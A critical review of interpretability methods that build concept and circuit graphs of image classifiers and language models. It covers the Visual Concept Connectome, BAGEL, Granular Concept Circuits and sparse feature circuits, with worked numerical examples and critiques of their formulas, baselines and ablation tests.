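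Laser scars appear in the retinopathy trails for both the severe and the proliferative grade, and Kori and colleagues count them among the features that ophthalmologists look at. But these scars come from photocoagulation, a treatment for advanced retinopathy. A network that relies on them may be recognising patients whom a doctor has already diagnosed and treated, and it could then do worse on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. The label for severe retinopathy groups the scars with dot-blot haemorrhages, a sign of the disease itself, so the trail doesn't show which of the two the network uses. Digitally removing the scars from the photographs and having the network grade them again would directly test whether it relies on the scars.

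## Graphs drawn from gradients and shared activity in image classifiers

Kori and colleagues drew their edges by switching off most of a layer. Other researchers leave the network intact while they draw the graph. Some compute gradients, which measure how a very small change in one layer affects a later layer. Others look for activity in two layers that rises and falls together across images.

The main example of the gradient approach is *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024). It builds a separate graph for each class that a network recognises, such as "tow truck", from 50 photographs of that class. The user chooses which layers to include but does not have to supply a list of concepts.

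### Finding the concepts

The method starts at the last chosen layer and divides each photograph into regions by grouping positions where that layer's activity is similar. It then moves back through the chosen layers one at a time, dividing each region again according to the current layer's activity. A truck on a road might first be separated from its background and then split into wheels and cab. The method uses the silhouette score to choose the number of pieces. ACE, an earlier method, divides images by colour instead, so its pieces may not match anything the layer distinguishes.

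Next, the method cuts out each region, sets everything around it to zero, enlarges it to the size of a full image and runs it through the network alone. This keeps the surroundings from affecting the region's activity, but it means the network processes images unlike any it was trained on.

Averaging over positions gives one list of numbers per region. The k-means algorithm then sorts the regions from all 50 photographs into 25 groups with similar activity, and the method discards small groups. Each remaining group is a concept, and its centre, q, is the average activity of its members.

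### The edge weight

To measure an earlier concept's influence, Kowal and colleagues represent it with a concept activation vector, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. A linear classifier learns to separate the concept's regions from random images, based on the earlier layer's activity. The vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's dividing plane and points to the concept's side. Kowal and colleagues test whether a small step along v moves a later layer's activity closer to a later concept, whereas the original method, TCAV, tests whether the step raises the score of a class.

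Let a be the earlier layer's activity on a region x, let g be the computation from the earlier layer to the later one, and let q be the centre of the later concept. The score for x is

S(x) = −v · ∇‖g(a) − q‖

The gradient ∇ is taken with respect to a, so S(x) is positive if a small step along v shortens the distance to q. The edge weight is the share of the later concept's regions for which this happens:

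e = (number of regions with S(x) > 0) / (number of regions)

(The printed formula lacks the minus sign and would count steps that lead away from q, but the accompanying text describes steps that lead towards it.)

Suppose the earlier layer has one unit, "wheel", and the later layer has one unit equal to 2 × wheel. The later concept has five regions, with wheel values of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.7. The later unit's values are 1.4, 1.6, 1.8, 1.8 and 3.4, and their average, q, is 2. Slightly more wheel moves the later unit closer to 2 in the first four regions and farther from 2 in the last, so the edge weight is 4/5, or 0.8.

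Now suppose the concept has four regions instead, with wheel values of 0.6, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.4. The centre is still 2, but two regions move closer and two move away, so the weight is 0.5. Kowal and colleagues treat a weight of 0.5 as no influence, yet wheel alone determines the later unit in both cases.

This problem isn't limited to the toy example. Because q is the average of the same regions that the method tests, some of them usually lie beyond it in any given direction. If g were linear, the steps towards q and away from it, weighted by each region's distance from q, would cancel exactly across the regions for every earlier concept, however strong its influence. Real networks are not linear, so their weights can differ from 0.5 for better reasons than a lopsided set of examples, but the weight alone doesn't show the reason.

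Kowal and colleagues screen out chance results by repeating the measurement with 20 sets of random images and dropping edges whose weight doesn't differ significantly from 0.5. An edge with a weight of 0.1 can pass this test, and it means the earlier concept usually pushes the later layer away from the later concept. The published graphs use darker lines for larger weights, so a strong negative influence looks like a weak connection.

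In a ResNet50, the weights average 0.414, 0.554 and 0.476 at the first three chosen layers, and 0.917 at the last, where the edges lead to the class. Averages near 0.5 could come from strong edges in both directions. The higher average at the last layer is hard to interpret because the edges there use the original TCAV measure, which depends only on whether the class score rises and so has no centre to overshoot.

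### Three checks

Kowal and colleagues first compared the size of the regions with the receptive field, the part of the image that can affect a unit. In the ResNet50, the receptive field widens from 43 to 435 pixels over the four layers chosen, while the average region grows from 4.2% to 47.9% of the image. ACE's regions stay at around 2% of the image. But because the method divides later regions to get earlier ones, regions cannot shrink from one layer to the next, whatever the network computes. In ViT-b, a transformer for images, the receptive field is the whole image at every layer, but the regions still grow from 10.0% to 54.1%.

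For the nodes, they ran an intervention. They took 50 random classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and picked one concept at random in each of four layers. At each of those layers, they changed the activity z to

z − ε q/‖q‖

where ε sets the strength of the suppression. As ε grew, accuracy on the class fell faster than when they subtracted random directions of the same length. This held for every network they tested.

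This shows that the concept centres lie along directions that matter for the network's accuracy, but random directions are a weak baseline. A layer may have hundreds of units, so a random direction barely overlaps with the layer's real activity. A concept's centre is an average of that activity and contains whatever is common to most images. Suppressing the centre of a random set of regions might therefore lower accuracy nearly as much. A better control would suppress concepts from other classes and check whether accuracy on the tested class falls as fast.

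The third check tests the edges. For each concept, Kowal and colleagues averaged the weights along each path from it to the class, then averaged the results across paths. They compared this "average path strength" with the total class score that the network gave the concept's regions when they were its only input. The two measures were positively correlated in all six networks for which they show plots, though they don't report the strength of the correlation in the text.

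Depth could produce this correlation without any help from the edges inside the network. Using the ResNet50 averages above, a typical path from the first layer has a strength of

(0.414 + 0.554 + 0.476 + 0.917) / 4 ≈ 0.59

while a path from the last layer has only the final edge, at 0.917. Regions in the last layer are also more than ten times as large, so they show more of the object and should get higher class scores. Both measures thus rise with depth. A correlation within a single layer would be better evidence, but Kowal and colleagues don't report one.

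Averaging the edge weights along a path also hides breaks in the path. A path with weights 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9 has a strength of 0.77, although the middle edge's weight of 0.5 indicates no influence.

None of the checks tests a trail. Shuffling all the arrows in the graph would not change the result of the suppression experiment, and the path-strength comparison involves no intervention on the network.

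### What small steps miss

A gradient has one clear advantage over a correlation, which is that it follows the network's own computation. If a later unit ignores an earlier one, the gradient between them is zero, however closely their activity matches. But it describes only small changes, and small and large changes can have very different effects. Suppose that a later unit computes

h = min(1, 5 × wheel)

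At wheel = 1, a small step changes nothing, so the gradient is zero. Setting wheel to 0, however, reduces h from 1 to 0. The reverse happens with

h = ReLU(wheel − 0.99)

Here the gradient at wheel = 1 is 1, but removing wheel lowers h by only 0.01. The connectome's edge weight would not distinguish a steep gradient from a shallow one, because it records only the sign of each score.

The concept activation vector can also reintroduce errors caused by correlation between concepts. If a classifier were trained on the truck photographs described earlier, where wheels and roads always appear together, its "road" direction would point partly along the "wheel" direction, and wheel's influence would be attributed to road. Cutting images into regions reduces this risk, since a piece of bare asphalt contains no wheel, but it doesn't help with concepts that occupy the same region, such as an object's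 colour and texture.

### Convolutional networks, transformers and a misread tricycle

The graphs are easy to read. In VGG16's graph for "tow truck", a ninth-layer concept for wheels on the road draws on two eighth-layer concepts, wheels and asphalt. In GoogLeNet's graph for "jay", the last layer separates blue jays from other jays, though the class label doesn't. Background concepts such as roads and trees also often have strong edges to the final class.

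Kowal and colleagues also counted the concepts in each layer, using graphs that covered all layers, and averaged the counts over ten classes. In VGG16, MobileNetv3 and a transformer called MViT, the number peaked at around 20 about a third of the way through the network, then fell to around two at the end. The final two usually correspond to the object and its background. The method allows at most 25 concepts in a layer, so the peak may partly reflect that limit.

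Convolutional networks and transformers differed most at the last layer, where the weights of the final edges varied more from concept to concept in transformers. For "tow truck", over half of the late concepts in a ResNet50 showed mainly background, compared with only one in MViT. Kowal and colleagues suggest that transformers may be more accurate because they distinguish better between important and unimportant concepts, but the five architectures differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't establish this. Training also affected the final weights, which averaged 0.634 in a ResNet50 trained to match images with captions and 0.917 in the same design trained on ImageNet labels.

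The choice of layers also affects how edge strength changes with depth. In the four-layer graphs, edges were generally stronger in later layers. When the graphs included all layers, average edge weights fell in later layers for VGG16 and stayed about the same for MViT.

Kowal and colleagues then used the graphs to examine why a ResNet50 had classified a photograph of a tricycle as a rickshaw. They divided the photograph into regions and matched each region to the nearest concept in the graphs for the two classes. The wheels and handlebars were closest to tricycle concepts. The background and the tricycle's collapsible hood were closest to rickshaw concepts from the second layer onwards, and they say this "may cause the error".

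The hypothesis is sensible, but some of the result was predictable. The network had classified the photograph as a rickshaw, so its late activity was bound to resemble that of rickshaws in some way. The useful information is which regions caused the resemblance and how early it appeared. Painting out the hood and running the photograph through the network again would show whether the hood was responsible, but the paper reports no such test.

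On one graphics processor, a four-layer graph takes 15 minutes on average and a graph of all layers takes 36 hours. Covering the 1,000 ImageNet classes would take about ten days with four-layer graphs or four years with full graphs. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) notes that even the full graph doesn't fully show which components of the network carry each concept.

### Methods based on shared activity

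Several methods from 2025 do not use gradients. *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs* (Chorna, Tarelkina and colleagues, 2025) presents the one with the simplest graph, BAGEL, a tool for finding biases in classifiers. The graph's nodes are classes, such as "husky", and concepts from a prepared list, such as "snow". For each layer and concept, BAGEL trains a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the layer's activity whether the concept is in the image. An edge joins a class to a concept, and its weight at each layer is the probe's average probability for the concept over images of that class. No edge joins two concepts, so the graph contains no trails. The closest thing to one is the change in a concept's weight from layer to layer.

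BAGEL colors an edge red, to mark a bias of the model's own, if the probe's average output reaches a threshold (0.5 by default) and the concept's frequency in the data is below it. In a network that distinguishes huskies from wolves, "forest", "mountain" and "wood" got red edges. But Chorna and colleagues train the probes as if each concept were present in half of the images. If a layer contains no information about a concept, such a probe will output about 0.5 for every image. A concept found in 10% of a class's images can then get a red edge because the layer contains no information about it.

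Chorna and colleagues tested BAGEL by taking the five concepts most skewed towards one class in the data and measuring how many of them each method found. On a set of mostly white dogs and black cats, TCAV found 90%, and the better of BAGEL's two variants found 80%. TCAV also did at least as well as BAGEL on two kinds of fox, although Chorna and colleagues conclude that BAGEL outperforms it overall and call TCAV less stable. This is an odd test for an explanation of a network, since someone could get a perfect score by counting concepts in the data and ignoring the network. Chorna and colleagues also caution that detecting a concept doesn't confirm that the model uses it.

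In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) draw paths without needing named concepts. They apply k-means to the activity of each chosen layer, and each resulting group of images is a node. The path of a new image is the list of groups it falls into, such as 2 → 5 → 1.

One test of the method used a network trained on pictures of cats and dogs, in which 90% of the cat pictures had a red patch and 90% of the dog pictures had a blue one. The network reached 96.5% accuracy on similar pictures but only 54% when the patch colours were random, so it had learned to rely on the patches. The cluster paths reflected this. One path contained 4,578 images, of which 4,576 had a blue patch. All but 52 of the images were dogs. The 52 cats are more informative, because at least 50 of them had a blue patch and the network had grouped them with the dogs.

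Kroeger and Bindschaedler also measured how well a path predicts the network's answer by training a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to guess a hair-colour classifier's output from the path alone. The forest matched the classifier on 71% of images given only the last layer's group and on 81% given the whole path. Dividing the last layer into 15 groups instead of five raised this to about 90%. They call this faithfulness, but it measures only prediction. In the toy example, road predicted "truck" perfectly without influencing that answer.

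Small rotations, shifts and changes of scale in the image affected the paths more than the answers. The groups stayed the same at about 78% of layers, while the classifier kept around 90% of its answers. Kroeger and Bindschaedler see this as an early warning that the network is becoming unstable, but it could equally mean that many of the boundaries between groups don't affect its answers. The researchers acknowledge that the paths are statistical correlations, which complement causal analysis.

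In *ConceptFlow*, Mu, Dou and colleagues (2025) went further and cut the connections that their graph identified. Each node in the graph is a hand-labelled concept at one filter, such as "cornered shape". To score a filter's concepts, Mu and colleagues make an image of the pattern that the filter has learned, lay it over the input and run the result through the whole network. An added module then gives each concept an attention score. For pairs of filters in adjacent layers, Mu and colleagues compare these scores across many inputs using Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how consistently two quantities rise together or move in opposite directions. They draw a link if the absolute value of the correlation exceeds a threshold. One resulting path runs from "vertical stroke" and "curve" to "cornered shape" and then to "digit 7".

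These links are correlations between two filters' scores, and they do not show that anything passes from one filter to the next. Both scores come from running the same photograph, with different patterns laid over it, through the same network, so they could easily correlate even if the weight between the two filters were zero. Mu and colleagues also found that most linked pairs of filters had links in both directions, from simple concepts to complex ones and back, and took this as a sign of iterative refinement. However, this kind of network sends information only forwards, and a correlation has no direction.

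Their pruning experiment is stronger evidence. They set the weights between linked filters to zero, lowering the threshold step by step to remove more connections. In a small network that sorts handwritten digits into odd and even, accuracy fell from 99.6% to about 50%, or chance, after they removed nearly 30% of connections. Removing the smallest weights caused a more gradual decline. When they removed only unlinked connections, accuracy was still about 60% with nearly 95% of them gone. The linked connections, taken together, mattered more, but this doesn't show that any single path works as labelled.

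The result was less clear for a network that sorts ten kinds of animal into carnivores and herbivores. Removing linked connections didn't cause the steepest decline, but it eventually brought accuracy down to 40%, while the other two methods levelled off near 60%. Mu and colleagues argue that a score below chance shows damage to essential semantic structure. But the two classes split 60 to 40, so a broken network would score 60% if it always gave the more common answer and 40% if it always gave the less common one.

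## Graphs learned by switching concepts off in image classifiers

Mu and colleagues drew their links from correlations and cut connections only afterwards, as a test. Other researchers first switch off parts of an image classifier, then use the resulting changes to draw the edges of a graph or to rank its concepts.

### Switching concepts off through an autoencoder

Harradon and colleagues took this approach in 2018 with a VGG19 that identified bird species and two networks that detected pedestrians, a VGG16 and a small six-layer network. They inserted autoencoders at several depths of each classifier. Each autoencoder converts a layer's feature maps into a set of coded images, one per concept, then decodes these into feature maps that the rest of the network uses.

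The training losses described earlier keep the final classification nearly the same. A further loss favours coded images with a few smooth, connected bright areas, which are easier to interpret. The experiment then had three steps:

1. Run many images through the network, each time setting every coded image to zero with probability 0.1, independently of the others.
2. Average each coded image into a single number and sort the numbers into two bins, low and high.
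3. Fit a Bayesian network, which is a graph with a table of probabilities at each node. Each table gives the chance that a concept is high for every combination of values in the layer before.

The fitted model can answer questions about interventions without further runs of the classifier. To rank the concepts, Harradon and colleagues defined the expected causal effect. It starts with the effect of setting a concept C to a value x on the probability of an answer y:

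effect(x) = P(y | do(C := x)) − P(y)

Both terms also take account of whatever is known about the image, apart from anything downstream of C. The expected causal effect averages over the values that C might have had, given *all* the evidence, including the network's answer:

expected effect = Σ P(C = x | evidence) × effect(x)

Suppose that "outline of a person" is high in 80% of images. Setting it to high makes the answer "pedestrian" 90% likely, and setting it to low makes it 40% likely. If nothing else influences both the outline and the answer, the overall probability of "pedestrian" is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8. The effects are therefore +0.1 for high and −0.4 for low. Once we know that the network answered "pedestrian", the probability that the outline was high rises to 0.72/0.8 = 0.9, and the expected effect is

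0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−0.4) = 0.05

This effect is small even though the concept can change the probability of the answer by 0.5, because the measure compares each setting with normal operation rather than with the concept's absence. If the outline were high in 99% of images and the network never answered "pedestrian" without it, the expected effect would be 0.009.

The sign also doesn't show whether a concept works for or against the answer. If a high outline made "pedestrian" 40% likely and a low one made it 90% likely, the expected effect would be +0.08, even though the concept works against that answer. If the network's answer weren't part of the evidence, the terms would cancel to zero in both examples. Harradon and colleagues don't state what evidence they used for their main results.

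### Pedestrians, outlines and feet

Those results cover 14 active concepts in the VGG16 pedestrian detector. The strongest concept at each depth had these expected effects:

| Autoencoder | Expected causal effect of its strongest concept |
|---|---|
| 1 (shallowest) | 0.017 |
| 2 | 0.028 |
| 3 | 0.057 |
| 4 (a person's outline) | 0.097 |
| 5 | 0.175 |

The paper doesn't describe what the strongest concept, at 0.175, responds to. For one photograph, the outline had an effect of 0.13, the largest of any concept on that image. A concept for feet, also at the fourth autoencoder, averaged only 0.0007, and Harradon and colleagues suggest that visible feet may not matter much to the classification.

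The values rise steadily with depth, but the fitted model would tend to produce this pattern anyway, because effects multiply along a chain of two-valued concepts. If one concept changes the probability of the next by 0.6, and the next changes the probability of the answer by 0.6, the first changes the answer's probability by only 0.36. Comparing concepts at the same depth, such as the outline and the feet, is therefore fairer. Even then, the feet could score low because that concept is nearly always in the same bin.

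Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *When Causal Intervention Meets Adversarial Examples and Image Masking*, reused the losses and the measure on other networks. They reported much smaller values, at most 0.014 in a chest X-ray classifier and 0.009 in one trained on ImageNet. When they also masked a random 10% of the X-ray image, the value of 0.014 fell to about −0.00001. They call the measure robust, but this drop makes it hard to rely on for partly hidden images. They don't report values for random directions or random groups of units, so it isn't clear whether 0.014 is large.

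### Intervening on the code

Harradon and colleagues intervened on the autoencoder's code to avoid the unnatural states that changing activations directly can cause. The autoencoder should learn how a layer's activations correlate, so its decoder should turn an altered code into a realistic pattern of activations.

Suppose two units always have equal values on real images, and an autoencoder represents both by one number, c. If both units are 1, setting only the first to zero gives (0, 1), which never occurs on real images, while setting c to zero gives (0, 0), which does.

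This works for correlations within a concept but not for those between concepts. If "head" and "outline" always appear together, switching off "head" alone gives the decoder a code it never received during training, so the result may not be realistic. Harradon and colleagues were limited to such interventions because their autoencoders kept the layout of the image and they only blanked out whole coded images. They didn't measure how natural the decoded activity was.

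Their losses also allow the decoder to change the activity somewhat if the classification stays the same. They wanted this freedom because it made the concepts easier to read, but the experiments therefore describe the classifier with autoencoders installed rather than the original classifier. Grant and colleagues later found that sparse-autoencoder reconstruction alone shifts a layer's activity, which suggests that this difference can matter.

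### Edges that nobody had to find

The interventions determined the probability tables, but they didn't determine which concepts are connected. Harradon and colleagues linked every concept to every concept in the next layer in advance. With 3, 3, 2, 2 and 4 active concepts at the five depths, the pedestrian model contains

3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 144

trails from the shallowest concepts to the deepest, and its arrows don't single out any of them. Harradon and colleagues mention learning the structure as future work.

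Linking only neighbouring layers matches the wiring of a VGG network, in which everything passes through each layer in turn. It matches the simplified concepts less well, because averaging a coded image discards where the concept appeared, and sorting the averages into two bins discards most of the information about its strength. The real network still passes this information on, so an early concept can affect a later one even when the binned values in the layers between them stay the same.

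Harradon and colleagues don't report a simple check of their fitted model, which would have been to switch off new combinations of concepts and compare the classifier's answers with the model's predictions. They chose two bins because this gave the data the highest probability under their model, but that doesn't test the model on new interventions.

### Growing a circuit from one neuron

*Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) uses interventions to decide which edges to include. The method builds several small graphs for a single photograph. The nodes are neurons, meaning filters in a convolutional network or hidden units in a transformer. A reader infers each neuron's concept from the images that activate it most strongly.

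A circuit starts from a root neuron, whose activation on the photograph is in the top 1% of its values across all images. Kwon and colleagues set that neuron to zero, leave the rest of the layer on and measure how far each neuron in the next layer falls. They ignore any rise and divide each fall by the total:

sensitivity of t = fall in t / sum of all falls

If the activations of three neurons change from 10 to 4, from 5 to 4 and from 3 to 5, the falls are 6, 1 and 0, since a rise counts as 0, and the sensitivities are 0.86, 0.14 and 0. A second score, the overlap, measures whether the two neurons respond to similar images. It is the share of the images that most activate the source neuron that also most activate the target. If each neuron has ten such images and six are the same, the overlap is 0.6.

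An edge must have an unusually high sensitivity, identified with a statistical method for finding extreme values, and an overlap above the layer's average. Each newly linked neuron then becomes a source, and the circuit grows until no more edges qualify. One photograph of a scoreboard produced 17 circuits, including ones for sky, flags and a clock.

This rule avoids some of the errors in Kori and colleagues' method because it removes one neuron from an otherwise intact layer instead of running one cluster alone. It can find both inputs of a neuron that needs them together, but it misses both if either input alone is enough.

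Dividing by the total also hides weak influence. Falls of 0.006 and 0.001 give the same sensitivities as falls of 6 and 1, so a neuron that barely affects the next layer can still have an edge that looks strong.

The overlap score removes links that Kwon and colleagues consider spurious, but it can also remove real ones. If a wheel neuron responds most to bicycles and a truck neuron to lorries, their lists share few images even if the truck neuron depends on the wheel neuron. The score therefore favours links between similar concepts over links from parts to wholes.

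In a ResNet50, some of the links may be little more than a channel copied from one block to the next. One published circuit includes channel 861 in four consecutive blocks, and others also repeat a channel number. A residual connection adds each channel's activity to the same channel in the next block. Removing a channel in one block will therefore lower its activity in the next, even if the next block's filters don't use it.

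### Removing the circuits

Kwon and colleagues tested the circuits on 100 random ImageNet photographs. They set the circuit neurons to zero and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of neurons, chosen either at random or from outside the circuits. The table shows the average logit, the class score before the network converts it into a probability.

| Network | Intact | Circuit neurons removed | Random neurons removed | Outside neurons removed |
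|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 15.66 | 16.12 |
| ResNet101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 13.80 | 14.58 |
| VGG19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.03 | 19.93 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.01 | 15.88 |

Removing circuit neurons lowered the score by about 8.6 on average, compared with 2.4 for random neurons and 1.6 for outside neurons. (The paper gives the last figure as 1.74, which doesn't match its table.) In three transformers, Kwon and colleagues measured accuracy instead. Average accuracy fell from 73.6% to 39.7% without the circuit neurons, but only to 72.8% without the same number of random ones.

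These differences are large, and the neurons clearly matter, but it is less clear that the *edges* helped to find them. Root neurons are by definition unusually active on the photograph, while many random neurons will already have activations near zero, so setting them to zero changes little. A better baseline would be equally active neurons from the same layers, chosen without using the edges.

One of Kwon and colleagues' results adds to this doubt. When they loosened the sensitivity threshold from the 95th to the 60th percentile, more neurons entered the circuits, but the score still fell by about the same amount. They suggest that only a small part of the network is active for any photograph and the rest is redundant. But the root neurons are in the circuits at every threshold, so they could cause most of the fall. Removing only the roots would show how much the rest of each circuit contributes.

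Kwon and colleagues conclude that the circuits are complete and faithful, defining faithful as able to do the task alone. But they didn't run the circuits alone. When they tested neurons outside the circuits, they removed only as many as the circuits contained and left the rest of the network working.

They tested edges directly in the last block of the ResNet50. Removing edges in order of sensitivity consistently reduced performance, and adding them back in that order improved it. An earlier gradient-based method by Rajaram and colleagues gave slightly steeper curves, so it was at least as good at finding important edges. But its circuits are for a whole class and don't separate the concepts in a photograph.

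Kwon and colleagues also used the circuits to run a test on a single mistake, in which a ResNet50 had classified a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. They found circuits for the photograph in the last block and switched them off in turn. The score for "schipperke" rose most when they switched off a circuit whose example images looked like soccer balls. Doubling the activity of a circuit related to schipperkes also raised the score. Kwon and colleagues don't say whether the network's classification changed, but the Visual Concept Connectome's tricycle example had no intervention of this kind.

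A separate survey of 33 people measured only how plausible the circuits seemed. More than 90% found the circuits' connections appropriate, and 70% thought the circuits captured more meaningful and diverse concepts than the connectome did.

### Cutting the paths to a class

A circuit built forwards from an active neuron may not reach the network's answer. In *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Ahmad, Béreux and colleagues (2024) instead worked backwards from the answer and intervened on connections rather than activations.

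They start with the last hidden layer and one class, such as the digit 3. For each neuron, they set its connection to the class to zero and record the change in the class score over many images of that class. They then use a statistical test to check whether the average change differs from zero. Neurons whose removal significantly lowers the score are called "critical", and those whose removal raises it are called "harmful".

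For each neuron in the previous layer, Ahmad and colleagues cut its connections to all the critical neurons at once, leave its other connections in place and measure the class score again. They repeat this back to the first layer. The cuts establish that every critical neuron affects the answer through critical neurons in the next layer, which a correlation or a nearby change in activity can't establish. But because they cut the connections as a group, one strong connection can bring several useless ones into the graph.

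A neuron can pass the statistical test without being important. If cutting a neuron's connections lowers the score by 0.01 on average, with a spread of 0.1 between images, the effect isn't significant with 50 images but is with 500.

The graph was very stable when Ahmad and colleagues weakened the connections instead of cutting them. Over 1,000 runs with different strengths, 98 to 100% of the neurons appeared every time. This shows that the choice between weakening and cutting makes little difference, but it doesn't rule out unnatural states, which either can cause.

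In their main test of importance, they removed the highest-ranked critical neurons from four ImageNet networks. Accuracy on the class dropped sharply before they had removed 20% of the critical neurons, and half of the critical neurons made up at most 3.8% of a network's neurons. They don't report the effect of removing the same number of random neurons, or whether removing the critical neurons harms other classes. Without the second comparison, the critical neurons could be ones that the network needs for every class, as Li and Subramani found for many circuits in language models.

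Ahmad and colleagues also switched off harmful neurons and report that this improved predictions for the class. Accuracy on a single class can rise just because the network gives that answer more often, so the method would also need testing on images of other classes. The nodes have no concept names, and they say the method is meant to help experts debug models, not to explain models to other people.

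### Whole trails and random trails

None of these three studies removed a complete trail and compared the result with removing random trails. Harradon and colleagues switched each concept off at random 10% of the time, so all five concepts on a given trail would be off together in only one run in 100,000. Kwon and colleagues removed branching circuits and used random neurons as a baseline, while Ahmad and colleagues removed shares of a class's critical neurons without a random baseline.

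Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, did remove whole paths. Their path has one neuron from each layer's feed-forward block, the part of a transformer that processes each token separately. They build it from the first layer onwards, each time adding the neuron that most increases a joint score based on gradients. For neurons with normal values w₁, w₂, …, this score is

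(w₁ + w₂ + …) × the average of (∂F/∂w₁ + ∂F/∂w₂ + …)

where F is the probability of the correct class and the average covers steps from all the neurons at zero to all at their normal values.

The formula can count the activity of a neuron that has no influence on F. Suppose F = w₁, so that F depends only on the first neuron, and the two neurons' values are 0.2 and 0.6. Removing both neurons lowers F by 0.2, but the score is (0.2 + 0.6) × (1 + 0) = 0.8, four times as much.

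The removal test doesn't depend on that formula. Wang and colleagues set every neuron on the path to zero, and did the same with paths from two other selection rules:

| How the path was chosen | ViT-B-16 | ViT-B-32 | ViT-L-32 | MAE-B-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most active neuron per layer | +0.07% | −0.15% | +0.16% | −2.80% |
| Influence pattern, an earlier gradient method | −0.50% | −1.24% | −1.41% | −15.67% |
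| Joint score | −2.40% | −3.81% | −5.28% | −26.50% |

The changes in accuracy are substantial for the removal of only twelve neurons from a network such as ViT-B-16. Activity alone doesn't explain them, because the most active neurons gave poor results. The comparison doesn't include random paths. It also doesn't show that the neurons form a trail, since twelve neurons that each contributed to the answer separately could have the same effect.

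Wang and colleagues also tried keeping the important neurons while removing others. In each layer, they protected between 1 and 50 of the neurons that appeared most often in a class's paths, and set 10 to 100% of the remaining feed-forward neurons to zero. Accuracy held up well, and was best with five protected neurons per layer. The attention heads, which move information between parts of the image, kept working, so this doesn't fully test whether the protected neurons are sufficient. If the test images came from the same class as the protected neurons, as the description suggests, the choice of neurons also gave the network some information about the correct class.

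Two studies of vision transformers include random baselines for larger graphs. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses features as nodes and compares its circuits with circuits of randomly selected nodes. One test removes a circuit's nodes in one layer and averages the fractional falls in the values of later nodes. If two later features fall from 10 to 4 and from 5 to 4, the result is (0.6 + 0.2)/2 = 0.4. This tests whether influence passes along the circuit, which is a separate question from whether the circuit accounts for the output.

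In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) test whether a selected set of a network's edges is sufficient to classify images. For each photograph, they use a second version in which software has removed the object and filled in the background. They go through the edges one at a time, replacing what each edge carries with its value from the second version, and keep the replacement if the class score barely drops. At the end, only the edges they did not replace carry information from the original photograph. They then measure how accurate the network still is, using randomly pruned edges as the lower bound.

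They report circuits up to ten times sparser than those of earlier methods. Using a realistic photograph without the object avoids the arbitrary zeros used in most of the other studies, although mixing edges from two photographs can still create an unnatural state. The nodes in their graphs are attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, each of which may handle many concepts.

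## Feature graphs in language models, including one in public use

Researchers have built graphs of language models using the features of sparse autoencoders as nodes. These features are narrower than attention heads or feed-forward blocks. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) presents such graphs for Pythia-70M, a small open model. In March 2025, the AI company Anthropic published a related kind of graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model then in public use.

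### Features and errors as nodes

Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders on each layer's attention output, feed-forward output and residual stream, the running total that all components add to. The autoencoders failed to capture 1 to 15% of the variance in the activity, and Marks and colleagues kept this error in their graph. Each node is one feature, or one error, at one token position. The features and errors add up to exactly the original activity, so the graph also shows how much of an effect passes through the errors, which nobody can interpret.

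They measure a node's importance by patching between two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" (clean) and "The teachers" (patch). A score m describes the model's output, here

m = log P("are") − log P("is")

The indirect effect of a node a is the change in m when a takes its value from the other input:

IE = m(clean | do(a := a_patch)) − m(clean)

If m is −3 for "The teacher" and rises to −1 when one feature takes its plural value, that feature's indirect effect is +2.

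Measuring this exactly takes a separate run for every node. A gradient gives an estimate for all nodes at once, from two forward passes and one backward pass:

IE ≈ ∇ₐm · (a_patch − a_clean)

The gradient is taken at the clean value, so the estimate can miss large effects in the same way as the Visual Concept Connectome. For most nodes, Marks and colleagues found it accurate, but it came out too low in the first feed-forward block and the early residual stream. They therefore averaged the gradient over ten points between the two values. This fixes the earlier example of h = min(1, 5 × wheel), where the gradient at wheel = 1 is zero although removing the wheel lowers h by 1. At the points 0, 0.1, …, 0.9, the gradient is 5 twice and 0 eight times (counting the corner at 0.2 as flat). The average is 1, and the estimate for setting wheel from 1 to 0 is −1, which is correct. (The printed formula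 adds the ten gradients without dividing by ten.)

Nodes stay in the graph if the size of their indirect effect exceeds a threshold. A similar estimate and a second threshold determine the edges.

### Features against neurons

The main test used four kinds of subject–verb agreement. In one, the model reads "The athlete that the managers like" and has to continue with "does" and not "do". Marks and colleagues set everything outside a circuit C to its average value and calculated

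faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the intact model and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. If m is 4 for the intact model, 2.5 for the circuit and 1 with everything ablated, faithfulness is 1.5/3 = 0.5. This is a test of sufficiency. For necessity, which they call completeness, they ablated the circuit, kept the rest and calculated the same score, which should then be near 0.

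Fewer than 100 nodes in a feature circuit accounted for most of the model's performance on new sentences, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Ablating a few of the feature circuit's nodes eliminated the performance, while doing so with neurons required ablating hundreds.

Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair to neurons. An error node contains everything the autoencoder missed at that point, so one node may do as much as many neurons. Removing the error nodes for the residual stream made the circuits perform much worse, while removing those for attention and feed-forward outputs did less damage. The scores also cover only the circuit from layer 2 onwards, since earlier components respond to specific words that may not recur in the test sentences. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) disputes the general point, arguing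 that circuits made of neurons are sparse too.

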